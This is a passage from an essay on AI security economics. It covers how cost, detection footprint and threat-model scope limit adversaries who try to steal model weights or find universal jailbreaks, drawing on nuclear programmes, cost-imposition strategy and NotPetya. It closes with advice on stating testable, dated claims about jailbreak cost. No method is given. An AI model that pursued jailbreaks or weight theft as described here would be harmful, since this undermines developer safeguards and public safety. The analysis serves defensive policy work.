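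The limit itself may not last, because AI is reducing the number of people an attack needs.

### A larger footprint

An inefficient route usually takes more equipment, electricity, staff and suppliers, any of which might reveal the project. If each purchase has an independent 1 per cent chance of attracting attention, a project with ten purchases has about a 10 per cent chance of being noticed, and one with 100 purchases has about a 63 per cent chance. Forcing an adversary to make ten times as many purchases can therefore expose them even if they can easily afford it.

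The chances are often not independent, however. Western analysts had ruled out calutrons as a method, so they overlooked every clue to Iraq's huge calutron plants. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a centrifuge plant inside a mountain near Qom, with room for only about 3,000 machines. That plant was compact and well hidden, but foreign intelligence agencies had been looking for that kind of project. A large footprint is most useful to a defender who already has some idea of what to look for.

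The protection that cost provides also shrinks as methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train today. If better algorithms cut that number threefold a year, the same run will fit under the US export rule's threshold of roughly 760 chips in 2.3 years, or in 1.4 years if they cut it sixfold. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that regulators would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that monitoring would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train such a model.

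Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear controls have been enormously expensive even without that problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that they have worked as well as they have partly because every bomb programme depends on a scarce physical material. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but only while dangerous models need a lot of them.

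### Money and people used up

An adversary who spends $1 billion on one project cannot spend it on another. In 1972 Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst, proposed that the United States compete with the Soviet Union partly by steering it into expensive responses. Strategists now call this cost imposition. Their favourite example is the American bomber force, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to keep thousands of fighters and missile launchers along its long borders. The money spent on those defences might otherwise have paid for offensive weapons.

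It is hard to tell how much of that spending the bombers caused. Soviet leaders might have spent much of the money anyway, because air defence was a separate branch of the armed forces with its own budget to protect, and because they remembered the German surprise attack of 1941. President Reagan's plan for a missile shield is another popular example, but Pavel Podvig studied Soviet documents on the response and found little sign that the plan drove the country into a ruinous effort to keep up.

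The strategy is normally worthwhile only if the adversary's extra costs exceed the defender's. By RAND's figures, security that forces a state to mount an OC5 operation instead of an OC4 one can add up to $990 million to the cost of a theft, or up to $198 million a year if the state tries once every five years. A defender who spent $200 million a year on security would roughly match the costs it imposed, though it would also benefit if some attempts failed.

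The people an attack ties up may matter more than the money it costs. An OC5 operation occupies 1,000 specialists, enough for ten OC4 teams. This benefits the other organisations those teams would have attacked, but not the developer if the thieves still take its model. A government might reasonably pay for security that ties up attackers in this way, on behalf of everyone else, but a company would have little reason to.

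The adversary may also keep something useful from its spending. China's spending on inefficient chip production, for example, built factories and trained engineers, which reduced its net loss. A defender who wants to drain an adversary's resources should prefer recurring costs from which the adversary learns nothing, such as replacing banned accounts.

### Should defenders leave out the strongest attackers?

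Defending against everyone may cost more than a developer can afford. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that the two highest levels of protection for algorithmic insights might need government help and could take years to put in place. In a 2014 column, the computer scientist James Mickens joked that there are only two threat models, Mossad and not-Mossad, and that nothing you do will save you from Mossad. A company that accepted this view would spend its money on defending against attackers other than Mossad.

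That second group contains most attackers, and modest obstacles send many of them elsewhere because, as Florêncio and Herley argue, criminals need methods that are profitable on average. Further precautions can cost more than they save. In 2009 Herley calculated that if Internet users spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, their time would be worth about a hundred times the total losses from such fraud.

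Measures against the strongest attackers can harm other defenders. Commey points out that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A state may be able to steal the model, distil it or use a foreign one, while the volunteers who maintain widely used software may have to wait. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43. The effect on states is therefore a poor argument for withholding a model, though withholding can still be the better policy because it also keeps the model from casual wrongdoers.

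The main objection to leaving out the strongest attackers is that they may do most of the harm. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. That year, victims of all Internet crime reported losses of about $1.4 billion to the FBI. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because many victims never report and most of those who do are American. Even so, this one state operation probably did more damage than a very large number of ordinary criminals.

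Weaker attackers can get hold of tools that stronger ones build. NotPetya spread partly through EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost control of. North Korean hackers had used the same tool a month earlier in the WannaCry attack. A hospital that left the NSA out of its threat model, reasonably thinking the agency was unlikely to attack it, would have overlooked the danger from everyone who later obtained the agency's tool. The same could happen with a stolen AI model, because a state with no wish to help terrorists might still fail to guard its copy.

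A developer can therefore justify not defending against the strongest states, but it should still include them in its estimate of the risk. If it cannot stop them, it should say so, as Anthropic does, so that others can decide what to do. A government, for example, can share intelligence, vet staff, threaten retaliation or decide that nobody should build the model until someone can protect it.

### What a cost claim has to state

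Developers can make claims about the cost of jailbreaking testable by specifying the attacker, the route, the unit of cost and the date. For example, a developer could claim that, in December 2026, a person working alone with less than $30,000 and no experience of jailbreaking would need more than 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak through the public chat service, and that no working one is in circulation. The last condition is there because one person's success could help others. Testers could try to refute this claim, but they couldn't check a statement such as "jailbreaking this model is too expensive."

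Each of these details limits what can be concluded from the claim. A claim about the chat service does not cover stolen weights or a rival's open model, and effort measured in hours can't be converted simply into dollars.

A claim that cost prevents misuse should be dated, because it will stop being true as costs fall. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that counts money among the barriers to misuse but concedes that, as costs fall, it "may become less of a barrier". The developer could also estimate when an adversary will be able to afford the attack. If training a dangerous model costs $1 million today and the adversary has $50,000, costs must fall twentyfold. That will take about 33 months if they fall threefold a year and 20 months if they fall sixfold. The developer should review the claim well before the 20 months are up, and sooner if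 somebody publishes a better method.

If one attacker can publish a jailbreak or leak a model's weights, a claim that cost protects the system has to hold against the most capable person who might be willing to do so, however few resources other attackers have.
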